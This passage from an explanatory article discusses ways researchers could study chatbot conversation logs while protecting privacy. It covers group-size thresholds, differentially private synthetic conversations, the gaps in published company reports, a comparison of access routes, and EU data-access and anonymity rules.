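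Fixed categories leak less than free summaries because they contain no text in which a secret could appear. But requiring at least 100 users per group does not provide differential privacy. Annamalai and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use fake accounts to bring a small group up to the minimum. If 99 of the users are fake and the attacker knows their answers, the group's total would reveal the hundredth user's answer. The researchers haven't tried this on OpenAI's system, and the attacker would also need to get the fake accounts into the right group.

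OpenAI's staff and their co-authors chose the categories and queries. An outside reader who wanted to divide the results differently could not submit a query.

### Synthetic conversations

A company could also train a model on its logs with differential privacy and publish conversations that the model generates. During training, software limits how much each user's conversations can change the model's weights and adds noise to every change. Anyone could then study the generated conversations without further permission, because reading them uses no more of the privacy budget.

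The privacy guarantee limits what the synthetic conversations can contain. Suppose a model trained without any real examples would invent a certain kind of conversation once in a million attempts. With an epsilon of 1 and a delta of zero, one user's data can raise that rate to at most 2.7 in a million. Ten users' data could raise it to at most 2.2%, since their effects multiply. The synthetic conversations might therefore include a danger that ten people have met, but will almost never include one that only one person has met.

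Synthetic conversations can be fluent without being realistic. For example, a model can write convincing requests for medical advice but produce twice as many as real users do. The company could check these proportions by publishing noisy counts of the same categories in the real logs. Both October 2025 Google papers on provably private insights name synthetic data as a future use of the system, but neither gives results on realism or the loss of rare events.

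Even imperfect synthetic conversations could be useful as mock data. The groups in Anthropic's pilot had to test their questions on WildChat, which differs from Claude's traffic. Synthetic conversations that imitated that traffic might have exposed the badly worded questions earlier.

### Whether a published report counts as access

Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (February 2025) reported that Anthropic was publishing all its data for outside researchers to review. The index drew on about a million conversations and kept only those about work, so someone studying emotional dependence on chatbots could learn almost nothing from the resulting data, even if Anthropic released all of it.

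OpenAI's study has similar gaps. Its exclusions include people under 18 and deleted or banned accounts, according to The Decoder's *New data from OpenAI and Anthropic show how people actually use ChatGPT*. Some of these exclusions have good privacy reasons, but together they rule out research on teenagers' dependence and on misuse serious enough for OpenAI to ban the user.

Outsiders can't check the reports against anything else either. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel of Stanford as saying there is "no independent source to corroborate it". Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that analyses real conversations to help fill this gap.

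| Route | Who can ask a new question | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M | Anyone | The conversations |
| Clio | Anthropic's staff, and three invited groups in 2026 | Descriptions and sizes of groups |
| Urania on Gemini's logs | Google's staff | Published statistics |
| Provably private insights | Google's staff | The code and privacy settings, but not the transcripts |
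| OpenAI's clean room | The study's authors | Published totals |
| Synthetic conversations | Anyone, once a company releases them | The invented text, but not how well it matches the logs |

Published reports are useful evidence, but they don't give researchers access to the logs. Anthropic concedes that companies' analyses often answer the companies' own questions. Its pilot came closer to giving access, because outsiders chose what to ask and could publish unwelcome answers, but Anthropic picked groups it already knew and ran every query itself.

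### European rules

Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers demand data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. Regulators can require the researchers to analyse the data in a secure processing environment, without taking it away. The article covers only services that the European Commission has designated as very large, with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot's logs are therefore covered only if the Commission designates the chatbot itself or the chatbot is part of a designated platform or search engine.

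European privacy rules also affect what a company can safely publish. Anthropic judges its releases by draft guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators. Under these guidelines, nobody should be able to single out a person in the data, link the data to other information about that person, or draw a specific conclusion about them. The guidelines help a company decide whether data is anonymous, but they don't require it to share data with researchers.
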